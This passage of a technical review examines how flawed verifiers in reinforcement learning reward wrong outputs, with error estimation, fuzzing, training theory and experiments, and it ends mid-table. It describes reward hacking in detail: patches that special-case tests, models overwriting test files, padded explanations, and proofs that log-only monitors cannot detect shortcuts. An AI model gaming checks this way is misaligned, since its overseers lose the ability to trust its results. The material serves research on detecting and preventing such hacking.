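The share of wrong answers a verifier accepts also depends on the agent's ability. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that on three coding benchmarks, fixed test suites accepted a larger share of the wrong programs when a stronger model had written them. The same pattern appeared with 19 reward models, which give a score instead of a verdict, but it disappeared once the pass mark was reset for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A pass/fail test suite has no pass mark to reset. The share measured on today's agent may therefore be too low an estimate for the better agent that training is supposed to produce.

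Averages over all tasks hide this variation. In the same paper, a language model that checked patches was more lenient on easy bug reports. Estimating its error rates separately for each report cut the error in forecasts on SWE-bench from 5.35 to 2.74 points. Even with a small sample, developers should report a verifier's error rates separately for easy and hard tasks.

### How many tasks the sample needs

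Wang and Qi calculated their language-model judge's strength of 0.70 from 80 airline runs, but those runs covered only 20 tasks, four times each, and all four accepted errors came from a single task. Whatever misled the judge on the first run of a task was still there on the second, so the later runs added little evidence about how it would do on a new task. The upper bound on the accepted-error rate is about 20% when calculated from the number of runs, but near 37% when calculated from the number of tasks.

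If errors on the same task have a correlation of c, then by a standard formula m runs carry as much information as m/[1 + (m − 1)c] independent ones. *Checking the Checkers* cites a correlation of 0.53 for the failures of answer checkers across groups of eight attempts. At that correlation, eight attempts carry as much information as about 1.7 independent ones, although some of the correlation may reflect the difficulty of the problem.

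Errors cluster even more when each task has its own verifier. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests how well language models write such verifiers. In one batch, about a third of 222 verifiers rejected every output, right or wrong, so their tasks could never reward a success. These verifiers accounted for more than 93% of all rejected successes. An average rejection rate would make the problem look moderate and spread across all tasks.

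Wang and Qi calculate that showing an accepted-error rate of 5% or less requires about 59 separate tasks that the agent failed, where the verifier accepts none of the wrong outputs. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no accepted errors in 59 tasks would be 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%. The table applies this calculation to the base rates above, assuming that the verifier accepts 90% of correct outputs and that the engineer wants at most 10% of accepted outputs to be wrong.

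| Agent's success rate | Highest tolerable accepted-error rate | Failed tasks needed, with no accepted error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 29 |
| 20% | 2.5% | 119 |
| 2% | 0.2% | About 1,500 |

Few teams can apply a reference check to 1,500 failures. Auditing the accepted outputs takes fewer labels. If 29 accepted outputs from 29 separate tasks were all correct, that would show that the hacked share is 10% or less. The agent would still need around 1,500 attempts to produce them at a 2% success rate, so the audit saves labeling but not computing. This limit on the hacked share applies only while the agent's success rate stays roughly the same.

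No published threshold for verifier strength fits every loop. Wang and Qi simulated weaker verifiers by randomly flipping the trusted check's verdicts, then had each one choose among eight candidate prompts. The loss from choosing badly stayed near zero down to a strength of 0.6 and reached 6.7 points at zero strength. The trend was not statistically significant with their 20 held-out tasks, and they estimate that confirming it would take about 220. The strength at which losses began also varied from 0.41 to 0.56, depending on how many runs the verifier averaged. They recommend a separate limit on the accepted-error rate, since two verifiers of equal strength can make opposite mistakes.

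### Two tests for a verifier that ignores its input

If a verifier's score stays constant when it should change, the failure can be detected without a labelled sample. The training-data gate on Wang and Qi's platform, which returned 0.250 however unbalanced the data were, gave a constant score in nine of the 37 configurations tested. With training data built from three source tasks, it never reacted to imbalance, but with six source tasks, the same model and prompt lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.37 as imbalance grew. For a different agent, the gate worked with three source tasks and failed with four, five and eight. A successful trial in one configuration is therefore weak evidence that the gate will work in another.

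Wang and Qi's first test is to *delete the signal*. An engineer copies a real input, removes every trace of the property the verifier should judge from the copy, and runs the verifier on both versions the same number of times. If the scores match, they don't depend on the property. Replacing the property with a neutral value isn't enough, because the prompt would still mention it. The test took 40 calls, and they advise repeating it whenever the model, prompt or request format changes.

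The second test is to *check the guarantees*. The engineer lists the request settings the verifier relies on and, for each one, sends an input whose answer would differ if the setting had no effect. On their platform, this test exposed the three settings that had never taken effect. The model provider rejected any request that combined a forced tool call with extended reasoning. The company's gateway dropped the required output format without reporting an error. The judge models did not accept temperature settings, which control how much the output varies between runs.

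A verifier can pass both tests and still be wrong. For example, a gate that gave unbalanced data a higher score would react to the signal, but in the wrong direction. A verifier that passes therefore still needs to be checked against the labelled sample.

### Probe texts, selection error and the sign of the gap

Another way to get known labels is to write outputs whose quality is fixed in advance. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* calls this a model-free audit, because it needs the verifier and some texts but no model to train.

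The task uses access rules that allow or block an AI agent's tool calls. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data. A model explains each decision by citing the features behind it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can try them all and work out exactly which features matter. An explanation's true score combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) with recall (the share of needed features that it cites).

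For each of 60 requests, the researchers generated six kinds of text:

- a faithful explanation
- one that cites half of the needed features
- one padded with all ten features
- one that gives only the decision
- one that gives the wrong decision
- one that cites only irrelevant features

They then took pairs of texts with different true scores and measured the selection error, or how often the verifier preferred the worse one.

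Suppose four of the ten features decide a request. The text that cites two of them has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which combine to a true score of 0.67. The padded text, which cites all ten features, has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1, for a true score of 0.57. The paper's "sufficiency proxy" is a verifier that checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision. All ten features are always enough, so this verifier gives the padded text the maximum score and ranks it above the better text.

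The audit also records the average of the verifier's score minus the true score. The verifier is *optimistic* if this average is positive and *pessimistic* if it is negative. The signs in the table come from a second audit, on the rules later used for training.

| Verifier | What it rewards | Selection error | Sign of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | The right decision, whatever the reasons | 0.504 | Optimistic |
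| Sufficiency proxy | Cited features that settle the decision | 0.208 | Optimistic |
| Recall-only | Needed features cited, with no penalty for extras | 0.132 | Optimistic |
| Random noise, 15% | The true measure, with 15% of citations flipped | 0.143 | Pessimistic |
| Outdated rules | The true measure, with one rule missing | 0.023 to 0.042 | Pessimistic |

An outcome-only verifier therefore judges decisions perfectly but chooses between explanations no better than chance. Outdated rules had the opposite effect, since removing one important rule changed 10.1% of all decisions but the verifier still ranked explanations almost correctly.

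The sign of the gap can distinguish verifiers that have similar selection errors. On the training rules, the sufficiency proxy and the 15% noise verifier had selection errors of 0.209 and 0.192, but only the proxy had a positive gap, and only training on the proxy led a model to pad its explanations.

For a pass/fail verifier, selection error on pairs of one right and one wrong output equals the average of the two error rates (12.5% in the example of 200 outputs), so it adds no new information. It is useful when a verifier gives partial credit or outputs differ in quality. In the login task, the probes could be a sound fix, a fix that handles only one of the two cases, a patch that recognises the test inputs, and a patch that blocks every login.

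The method depends on knowing the true score, which the researchers could compute only because the set of requests was small and closed. It carried over to 14 real access policies, where the outcome-only verifier had a selection error of 0.488, compared with 0.165 for the sufficiency proxy. Where the true score can't be computed, people would have to rank the probes, and they can include only the kinds of bad output they think of.

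### Fuzzing the verifier

Fuzzing, a method from software testing, feeds a program large numbers of deliberately awkward inputs to see where it breaks. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applies it to verifiers in five steps:

1. Write simple tasks with known answers.
2. Generate outputs that contain particular kinds of mistake, and label each output right or wrong.
3. Run every output through the verifier and through a stricter version of it.
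4. Save every verdict.
5. Calculate the error rates from the saved records, and inspect the outputs that the first verifier accepts and the stricter one rejects.

Ray planted common bugs in three verifiers. The mathematics verifier took the first number in a reply as the answer. The tool-call verifier checked that calls written in JSON, a structured text format, had the required fields, but it ignored the fields' values. The code verifier ran only the visible tests, and it also accepted programs that just printed the expected text.

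| Verifier | Wrong outputs accepted | Most effective repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83% | Require a marked final answer |
| Tool calls | 87% | Check the values as well as the fields |
| Code | 56% | Ignore printed text and add hidden tests |

The stricter versions accepted none of the same wrong outputs. This result is weaker evidence than it looks because Ray designed both the mistakes and the checks that catch them.

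The tests of existing open-source software are more informative. The library math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs, all of which had the right number somewhere in the text but no clearly marked final answer. The library jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it failed to parse any of them. Ray therefore recommends reporting how many outputs a verifier could process alongside its error rates.

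Ray also measured how quickly a search could find an error that the verifier accepted, using only the verifier's rewards. Two queries were enough in 94 of 100 trials for mathematics and 98 of 100 for tool calls. The search drew on a fixed pool of templates, many of which exploited the bugs, so a real model would probably need more queries. Searching finds errors that a single pass misses. *Checking the Checkers* describes an attacker program that looked for incorrect patches able to pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The program found one for 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt and for 28.5% when it could revise its patch.

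Fuzzing can also measure rejected successes without human labels. *Where the Verifier Fails* rewrote correct mathematical answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so every rejection was an error. Four widely used verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of one verifier's failures, and fixing those is easier than extending a program to parse more mathematics.

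### Errors outside the sample and errors in the reference

Measuring a verifier before training has some proven predictive value. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) sampled programs once from models before training to find the tasks whose tests accepted wrong code. The results predicted where training would later reward wrong code, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.81 in three model families. However, the models were small and the training runs were short, which gave a model little opportunity to discover a shortcut it didn't already use.

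A shortcut that never appears in the sample contributes nothing to the measured error rate. *Where the Verifier Fails* describes a verifier that allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted answers that were off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more and rejected them when it was smaller. A sample containing only problems with answers below 10,000 would have shown that the verifier never accepted off-by-one errors, although it accepted all of them on problems with larger answers.

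Model-based verifiers can also approve replies that contain no answer. *Checking the Checkers* cites experiments in which verifiers approved replies consisting only of a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B approved 80.6% of these replies and OpenAI's o1 approved 6.0%. An ordinary sample of an agent's work would contain few such replies, if any, so engineers have to add them deliberately.

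The reference check can also be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, accept 15.3% of the programs that a more thorough set of tests rejects. When researchers inspected these programs, only about half were wrong, so treating the stricter tests as the truth would have roughly doubled the count of accepted errors.

Errors in the reference also limit how low an error rate anyone can demonstrate. Suppose the reference mislabels 5% of outputs in a balanced sample. A perfect verifier would then appear to have an accepted-error rate of 5%, and a larger sample would only make that wrong figure more precise. Only a reference with almost no errors could demonstrate the 0.2% rate that very hard tasks require. Rechecking every disagreement between the verifier and the reference removes much of this problem, because most of the reference's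 isolated mistakes show up as disagreements.

Rechecking doesn't help when the verifier and the reference make the same mistake. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* collected 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of them were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. If one such judge serves as the reference for another, they will often agree on a wrong answer, and the verifier will look more accurate than it is. The reference should therefore use a different kind of evidence. For the login task, that could mean starting the repaired program and trying to log in with a password of blanks.

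## Why training on a flawed verifier keeps shortcuts

Even a carefully measured verifier will usually accept some wrong outputs. A shortcut that passes earns the same reward as a real solution, so training on that reward does not push the model to replace the shortcut with the solution.

### Training as a filter

The simplest version of this argument concerns *KL-regularised* training, which rewards the model for passing the verifier and charges it for moving away from its starting point. KL divergence measures the distance moved. For each output, it takes the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then averages these values over the outputs of the trained model. It is zero if nothing has changed. Training maximises

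average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model,

where β is the price of moving. A large β keeps the model close to where it started, and as β approaches zero, only the reward matters.

This objective has an exact solution, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives by treating the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. *Wrong the Same Way* applies the solution to verifier errors. For each output,

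new probability = starting probability × exp(reward/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since every accepted output has a reward of 1, every accepted output is multiplied by the same factor, whether it is right or wrong. Training therefore acts as a filter. It makes accepted outputs more common but leaves the proportions among them unchanged.

Suppose 30% of a model's initial patches for the login task are real fixes, 10% only recognise the test inputs, and the verifier rejects the other 60%.

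| β | Correct | Shortcut | Rejected | Reward | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.40 | 25% |
| 1 | 48% | 16% | 36% | 0.64 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 21% | 17% | 0.83 | 25% |
| 0.25 | 73% | 24% | 3% | 0.97 | 25% |
| Approaching 0 | 75% | 25% | 0% | 1.00 | 25% |

As the reward rises from 0.40 to 1.00, shortcuts and real fixes both become two and a half times as frequent. The agent has therefore improved, and this isn't reward hacking. But training with a perfect verifier would have made the same model 100% correct, and the reward would also have ended at 1.00.

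The hacked share is much higher on hard tasks. If an agent succeeds on 2% of attempts, and the verifier accepts 15% of failed attempts and rejects 10% of correct ones, then 89% of the accepted attempts are hacked. If those figures described a single task, training on the accepted attempts would produce a model that passes the verifier every time and is wrong 89% of the time.

The filter preserves the mix of correct and hacked outputs on each task, but the hacked share across all tasks can still change. Suppose the verifier accepts 80% of outputs on an easy task and 10% on a hard one, and that 5% of the accepted outputs on the easy task and half of those on the hard task are hacked. The overall hacked share is (0.04 + 0.05)/0.90, or 10%. Once the model passes both tasks every time, it is (0.05 + 0.50)/2, or 27.5%. An audit of all accepted outputs would show the hacked share nearly tripling,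 even though neither task's mix had changed. *Wrong the Same Way* therefore calculates the hacked share for each task and averages the results.

### What happens without the KL term

Some recent training methods drop the KL term. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that all models that always pass then get the same reward. On the login task, a model that always writes real fixes, a model that always special-cases the tests and a model that does either at random all score 1. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) makes a similar point about tasks with several correct solutions. RLVR raises the total probability of these solutions but doesn't control how it is divided among them, and GRPO shifts probability towards the solutions that are already most likely.

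The final mix therefore depends on the path that training takes. In the simplest model of training, each output has its own adjustable parameter and training follows the exact gradient of the reward. For two accepted outputs with probabilities a and b on a task with pass rate V, the logarithm of a/b changes at a rate proportional to

(a − b)(1 − V).

The more common output's lead grows, and the process slows as the pass rate approaches 1. Two starting points with the same hacked share lead to very different results when this rule is applied until the reward reaches 0.99. Both calculations treat the rejected 60% as a single output.

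| Starting outputs | Hacked share at the start | Hacked share at a reward of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| One correct fix at 30%, one shortcut at 10% | 25% | About 4% |
| Thirty correct fixes at 1% each, one shortcut at 10% | 25% | About 62% |

In the second case, real fixes together are three times as common as the shortcut, but the shortcut is the most common single output. This could matter in practice if a model can write a correct fix in many ways but always writes the shortcut in the same way. A real language model doesn't have a separate parameter for each output, so training on one version of a correct fix would also make other versions more likely, and the effect would probably be smaller.

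Adding back a small KL penalty doesn't reliably restore the original mix. The filter result assumes that the model can represent the ideal distribution exactly, which a real network usually can't. Dymetman compares two imperfect candidates in a toy problem with five outputs, three of which the verifier accepts. One candidate passes 93% of the time and almost preserves the original mix, while the other passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one output. In his example, the second candidate scores better on the objective whenever β, the weight of the KL penalty, is below about 0.06. As β shrinks further, training tends to collapse onto fewer and fewer accepted outputs, and the verifier doesn't affect whether those are correct.

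### When the hacked share grows

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* derives a general condition for the growth of the hacked share when training follows the exact gradient. It divides outputs into correct ones (G), shortcuts or "hacks" (H), and rejected ones (N). For each group, there is a direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. If s_G, s_H and s_N are these directions and q is the hacked share, then q grows exactly when

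(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The second term is the *hack bias*. Shortcuts contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted outputs. This term is never negative, and it creates a feedback loop because a larger share increases the bias if the directions stay the same.

The first term, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, is positive if a change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours shortcuts over correct outputs. For example, a coding agent may start to pass more often because it pays closer attention to what the tests expect, which also helps it special-case them. If it passes more often because it reads the whole login function before editing, leakage is probably negative, because that habit helps real fixes more than shortcuts.

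A growing hacked share doesn't always mean reward hacking. Suppose the verifier's acceptance rate rises from 80% to 90% while the hacked share rises from 25% to 30%. Correct outputs still increase, from 60% to 63% of the total. If the hacked share rises to 40% instead, correct outputs fall to 54% while the reward goes up by the same amount. In general, with acceptance rate p, correctness falls when

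p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p).

The paper tests these conditions in a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the model sees a prompt, makes one choice and gets a reward. Each of the eight prompts has 16 correct responses, 16 shortcuts and 16 rejected responses. The model has only four parameters, shared across all prompts, so the researchers could calculate every probability exactly. The verifier initially accepts two thirds of the responses. The paper's formulas give the starting values in the table.

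| Initial hacked share | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | What happened to correctness as reward rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | It rose too |
| 0.3 | −1 | 1.2 | +0.2 | It rose, then fell |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | +1.0 | It fell throughout |

The run that started at 0.3 is the most worrying for an engineer because an early comparison with the reference check would have shown real progress. The decline came later, while the reward was still rising. A small neural network trained on similar data gave the same three results.

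The starting hacked share doesn't determine the outcome by itself. The researchers repeated the 0.3 run with the same accepted responses but different rejected ones, which changed only the leakage. Correctness began to fall almost immediately at a leakage of +1 but rose throughout at −3. An audit of accepted outputs would have given the same result in both cases.

Experiments with language models give similar results. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models against verifiers that wrongly rewarded a particular behaviour. The damage depended mainly on how often the model already showed that behaviour and how well the behaviour matched true correctness. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a model was trained on the sufficiency proxy to explain access decisions. This proxy doesn't penalise irrelevant features. After 150 steps, the model's proxy score was 0.940, but its true score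 had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three decided the request. Training the same starting model on the exact measure raised its true score to an average of 0.871 in two runs, so the task was learnable and the proxy caused the decline.

### One set of weights for every task

A model uses the same weights for every task, so a reward on one task can change its behaviour on the others. *Wrong the Same Way* shows that this effect can spread a shortcut or suppress it.

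Suppose a model sometimes gives the same wrong answer on many tasks, and the verifier accepts it on a fraction u of them. If every task has the pass rate V, the answer scores 1 − V above average where the verifier accepts it and V below average where the verifier rejects it. If the model gives the answer equally often on every task, and training on one task affects all the others equally, the net push is proportional to

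u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

Training makes a wrong answer more common if the fraction of tasks on which the verifier accepts it exceeds the pass rate. If a wrong answer is accepted on half the tasks and the pass rate is 40%, the push towards it is 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1. At a pass rate of 90%, the push is −0.4, so training can first spread a shortcut and later suppress it. Training never suppresses a shortcut that is accepted on every task, because the pass rate can't exceed 100%. A patch that recognises the login tests' inputs works on one task, but overwriting the test file could work on all of them.

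The researchers tested this on 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. They used a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with only about 100,000 parameters. Its answers were two-digit strings from 00 to 99, so the researchers could calculate the probability of every answer at every step. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one of the 99 wrong ones. It therefore always accepted about 1% of the wrong answers, and the researchers varied only how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer.

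| | Hacked share, averaged over problems | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.128 | 0.441 |
| After training, a different wrong answer for each problem | 0.025 | 0.974 |
| After training, one wrong answer for all 64 | 0.160 | 0.840 |

The hacked share fell sharply when each problem had its own wrong answer, whereas a pure filter would have left it at 0.128 in both cases. The rise to 0.160 is less certain because one very bad run raised the average above the starting value. Across ten runs, the final values ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, with a median of 0.11. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the same transformer, the number of problems sharing the wrong answer made almost no difference, which is strong evidence that shared weights caused the effect.

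The result also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

| Learning rate | Change in hacked share, separate wrong answers | Change in hacked share, one shared wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

Wrong answers shared by more problems did better at every learning rate in the table, but the rate determined whether they ended above or below their starting level. With the shared answer, the verifier's final reward was at least 0.997 at all four rates, so an engineer choosing a rate by reward alone could easily pick 0.003 over 0.001 and get a far worse model. GRPO with groups of eight showed a similar contrast, with changes of −0.103 and +0.663.

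Whether training keeps a shortcut depends on how often the model gives the wrong answer on tasks where the verifier accepts it, compared with tasks where the verifier rejects it. In another experiment, the researchers started with a model that gave one wrong answer about equally often on every problem. Even when the verifier accepted that answer on half the problems, training with shared weights suppressed it more than training with separate parameters did. A verifier's accepted-error rate doesn't measure this difference in how often the model gives the wrong answer, which helps explain why two patches that remove the same number of errors can differ so much in value.

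*Wrong the Same Way* suggests that this could explain why earlier studies disagree about whether RLVR only preserves shortcuts or also spreads them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, where each task had its own faulty tests, found no growth in rewarded wrong code on individual tasks. Khalifa and colleagues found that training amplified a shortcut that works on every task, editing the test file. The explanation is still a hypothesis, because nobody has measured the overlap between tasks in either study. The multiplication model is also tiny, and the researchers planted its wrong answers during earlier training instead of letting it discover them. The simple u − V rule is a rough guide. Even with a small correction, it correctly predicted the direction of the other problems' total effect for 71% of the averages over problems, but for individual problems it was right 53% of the time, which is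 close to chance. A fuller version, which uses the measured frequency of the wrong answer on each problem and the measured influence of each problem on the others, got 93% and 70% right.

### What the training record cannot reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that logging more of the training run is not a general way to catch shortcuts, even if the log contains every prompt, output, verdict, weight, probability and gradient.

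The proof of the first of three results compares two worlds with the same verifier, starting model and random numbers. Every accepted output is correct in the first world, but some are wrong in the second. Training uses only the verdicts, so the model produces the same first output in both worlds, gets the same reward and is updated in the same way. Every later step is then identical too. Because the two logs match, any monitor that reads only the log must raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither. Its chance of detecting shortcuts therefore equals its chance of a false alarm, however long the log is.

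The second result is that the verdicts can't identify the wrong outputs, even when an engineer knows that some exist. The argument compares two worlds, where the correct outputs in one are the shortcuts in the other. On the login task, a real fix and a patch that recognises the test inputs get the same verdicts. Any label a monitor gives an accepted output is right in only one of the two worlds, so the monitor has at least a 50% chance of error in one of them.

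The third result shows that no correction based only on the log is guaranteed to make shortcuts less likely without also making correct outputs less likely. If the shortcuts and the correct outputs were swapped, a correction that had worked would instead make correct outputs less likely and may protect the shortcuts.

A KL penalty has the same limitation, since it limits how far the model moves but doesn't steer it towards correct outputs. In the filter example, keeping the shortcut from rising above 15% requires a β of about 1.2, but correct fixes then stop at 45% and the reward at 0.60. In the multiplication experiment with separate wrong answers, a penalty with β = 0.3 brought the hacked share back to its starting value. It also cut true accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because training without the penalty had been suppressing the wrong answers. A KL penalty helps only if the starting mix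 of outputs is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

The researchers also tried gradient regularisation, which penalises the model when small changes to its weights would alter the reward sharply. In one version of the bandit, correct responses, shortcuts and rejected responses were equally common at the start. At the strongest setting, training spent less than a quarter of the recorded time reducing shortcuts without also reducing correct responses. With the two labels swapped, it never did this.

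These results rule out a guarantee that covers every possible definition of correctness, but a monitor can still succeed on a particular task. A person who reads the login patch knows that recognising two test inputs doesn't close a security hole. That knowledge isn't in the log, and it rules out any definition under which the patch counts as correct. Audits add the same kind of information, and the paper uses them in projected audit correction, which steers weight updates away from shortcuts.

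### Relaxing the assumptions

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct output. If it does, training removes those correct outputs along with the wrong ones. In the filter example, suppose the verifier rejects a third of the real fixes. Accepted fixes then make up 20% of all outputs and shortcuts 10%, so training ends with 67% correct and 33% shortcuts, compared with 75% and 25% when the verifier accepts every real fix. The growth condition still applies to the accepted outputs, but a fall in shortcuts no longer guarantees a rise in correctness, because rejected correct outputs may disappear faster than accepted ones increase. The three impossibility results still hold, because allowing another kind of error only adds to the possible worlds.

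Another assumption is that the verifier and the mix of tasks stay fixed. Adding tests or reordering tasks changes the hacked share without changing the weights, so a mid-run drop may not be due to learning. Even a fixed verifier's error rate can change as the model improves. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that worked without reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong outputs from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Nobody has directly measured how often this gives a model new verifier errors to exploit during reinforcement learning.

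The growth condition also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Real training estimates gradients from a few outputs and takes finite steps, often with an optimiser that rescales them. In the bandit, finite steps stayed close to the theory, with errors of around 0.01 at the largest step size tested. This may not hold elsewhere, since a larger learning rate in the multiplication experiment could reverse the direction of the change. A small language model trained with ordinary GRPO also showed rising reward and falling correctness, so the problem doesn't depend on the idealised assumptions. The proofs about detecting and identifying shortcuts don't need exact gradients. They apply to any training procedure that learns about correctness only through the verifier, whatever the optimiser or step size.

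## Which verifier errors are tolerable and which ruin training

The harm a flawed verifier does varies widely across published experiments. In some, a model trained on verdicts that were wrong a fifth of the time was almost as good as one trained on correct verdicts. In others, one mistake in the verifier took a model from solving most of its tasks to almost none.

Part of the disagreement comes from the term "error rate", which can describe very different faults. A verifier might accept 15% of wrong patches for the login task and reject 10% of real fixes at random. If every wrong patch has a 15% chance of passing, a real fix earns an average reward of 0.90 and a wrong patch earns 0.15, so training favours the fix. If instead 15% of wrong patches pass every time, including one that recognises the test inputs, that patch earns 1.00 and training favours it over the real fix. A labelled sample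 would give the same two error rates in both cases.

### Experiments in which noise did little harm

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the open model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP. The reward was the share of a problem's three unit tests that the program passed. To add noise, they randomly decided, each time a problem came up in training, whether to invert every test result for the whole group of attempts at it, swapping passes and failures. They then scored the trained models on 90 other problems with the true test results.

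Training with no inverted groups raised the score from 0.487 to 0.890. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average result stayed within one point of that. The 95% interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so the true loss could be larger than one point. At 30%, the average was two points lower than with clean training. At 40%, the share of programs that passed all three tests fell from 81% to 76%.

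Even this much noise can have little effect because of how GRPO computes advantages. In a group of eight attempts with three successes, each success gets an advantage of +1.29 and each failure −0.77. Inverting the group's rewards reverses the signs, so each success gets −1.29. If 20% of groups are inverted, the average advantage for a success is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 1.29, or about +0.77. That is 60% of the clean value, and it stays positive as long as fewer than half the groups are inverted.

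Inverting whole groups is a mild form of noise, however. When Plesner and colleagues flipped the verdicts on 10% of attempts individually, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for flipping whole groups at the same rate and 0.900 for clean training. Flipping individual test results gave 0.854. The 0.864 and 0.854 figures each rest on only two runs, but a difference is plausible. In a group of eight, a 10% chance of flipping each attempt corrupts at least one verdict in 57% of groups. If only one attempt is correct and one failure flips to a pass, training reinforces both equally.

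A 0.25 penalty for any reply without a code block also helped the model, because the noise never affected that penalty. Early replies often ran out of space, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish and format an answer.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, provide a theory for results like these. If w is the share of wrong outputs, their simplest model of GRPO predicts that w falls at the speed

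η × J × w²(1 − w)² / σ,

where η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the verifier's rewards, and J is Youden's index (1 minus the two error rates). If J is positive, wrong outputs eventually disappear however noisy the verifier is. If J is zero, training has no direction, and if it is negative, correct outputs disappear. Noise therefore changes the speed of training but not its destination. At J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps.

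Experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model, on Python tasks confirmed the boundary at J = 0, with accuracy rising when J was positive and falling when it was negative. The claim about where training ends up has less support. *Checking the Checkers* reports that at J = 0.3, accuracy reached 14.6% or 16.0%, depending on the mix of errors, compared with 20.8% for clean training. Longer runs might have closed the gap. With a KL penalty, however, the theory predicts an endpoint that depends on J, so more training might not help.

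*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* is the closest of these studies to practice because its errors came from real, incomplete test suites. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while held-out accuracy differed by only 0.20. The amount of wrong code the tests rewarded didn't grow over 800 steps. A comparison with stricter tests suggested that the starting model already wrote the same wrong programs as the trained model.

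### Experiments in which training found the error

Egashira and colleagues' *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* used arithmetic tasks and planted verifier errors tied to particular words. *Checking the Checkers* reports that with a correct verifier, the model solved 85.6% of tasks on the first attempt. When the verifier also accepted any answer containing the word "python", this fell to 0.6%. When it accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Random errors in the same study mostly delayed learning.

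Khalifa and colleagues' *Countdown-Code* (2026) let models overwrite the file that tested their work. *Checking the Checkers* reports that only two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone, and their true reward stopped rising. The researchers also trained six models on recorded solutions before reinforcement learning, and 1.2% of those solutions contained the cheat. That was enough for two of the six, both Qwen models, to begin cheating within 100 steps, and their true reward collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all, although they could have cheated on every task.

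*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest controlled comparison of a weak verifier with a stricter one. Each of its logic puzzles describes some trains and labels them eastbound or westbound, and the model must find a rule such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The weak verifier checks only whether the rule gives the right labels, so it also accepts an answer that lists the eastbound trains by name. The stricter verifier renames the trains and checks again, so the list fails but a real rule still works.

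The researchers trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, an open reasoning model, for about 500 steps, one with a lenient verifier as the reward and the other with a strict one. In the lenient-reward run, the two verifiers' scores rose together until around step 250. The lenient score then kept climbing while the strict score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the strict-reward run, the gap stayed near zero. Only the reward differed, so the lenient verifier probably caused the gap, but this is one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle.

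Another result from Plesner and colleagues supports this side of the dispute. They replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted the test results, and the outcome depended on which model they used as the judge. Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the reward from the judge rose. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct work, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong work. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers didn't test the two judges on the same outputs, so the cause could be the number of errors, their kind, or both.

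### Seven degraded verifiers and one exact score

Most of these studies could check true correctness only at intervals or on a separate set of tasks. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* calculated an exact correctness score for every explanation of an access decision produced during training, regardless of which verifier supplied the reward.

The researchers started each run from the same copy of Qwen3-4B, which they had already trained on sample explanations. This starting model had a true score of 0.731 on 96 held-out requests. Each run lasted 150 steps with groups of eight outputs. The losses in the table are relative to training on the exact score, and the last column comes from a replication in different software with an add-on adapter of the same size. Cells with two figures show the results of two runs.

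| Verifier used as the reward | True score at the end | Steps without an update | Loss | Loss in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 | None | None |
| Outdated rules | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 | −0.003, 0.031 | −0.006, −0.013 |
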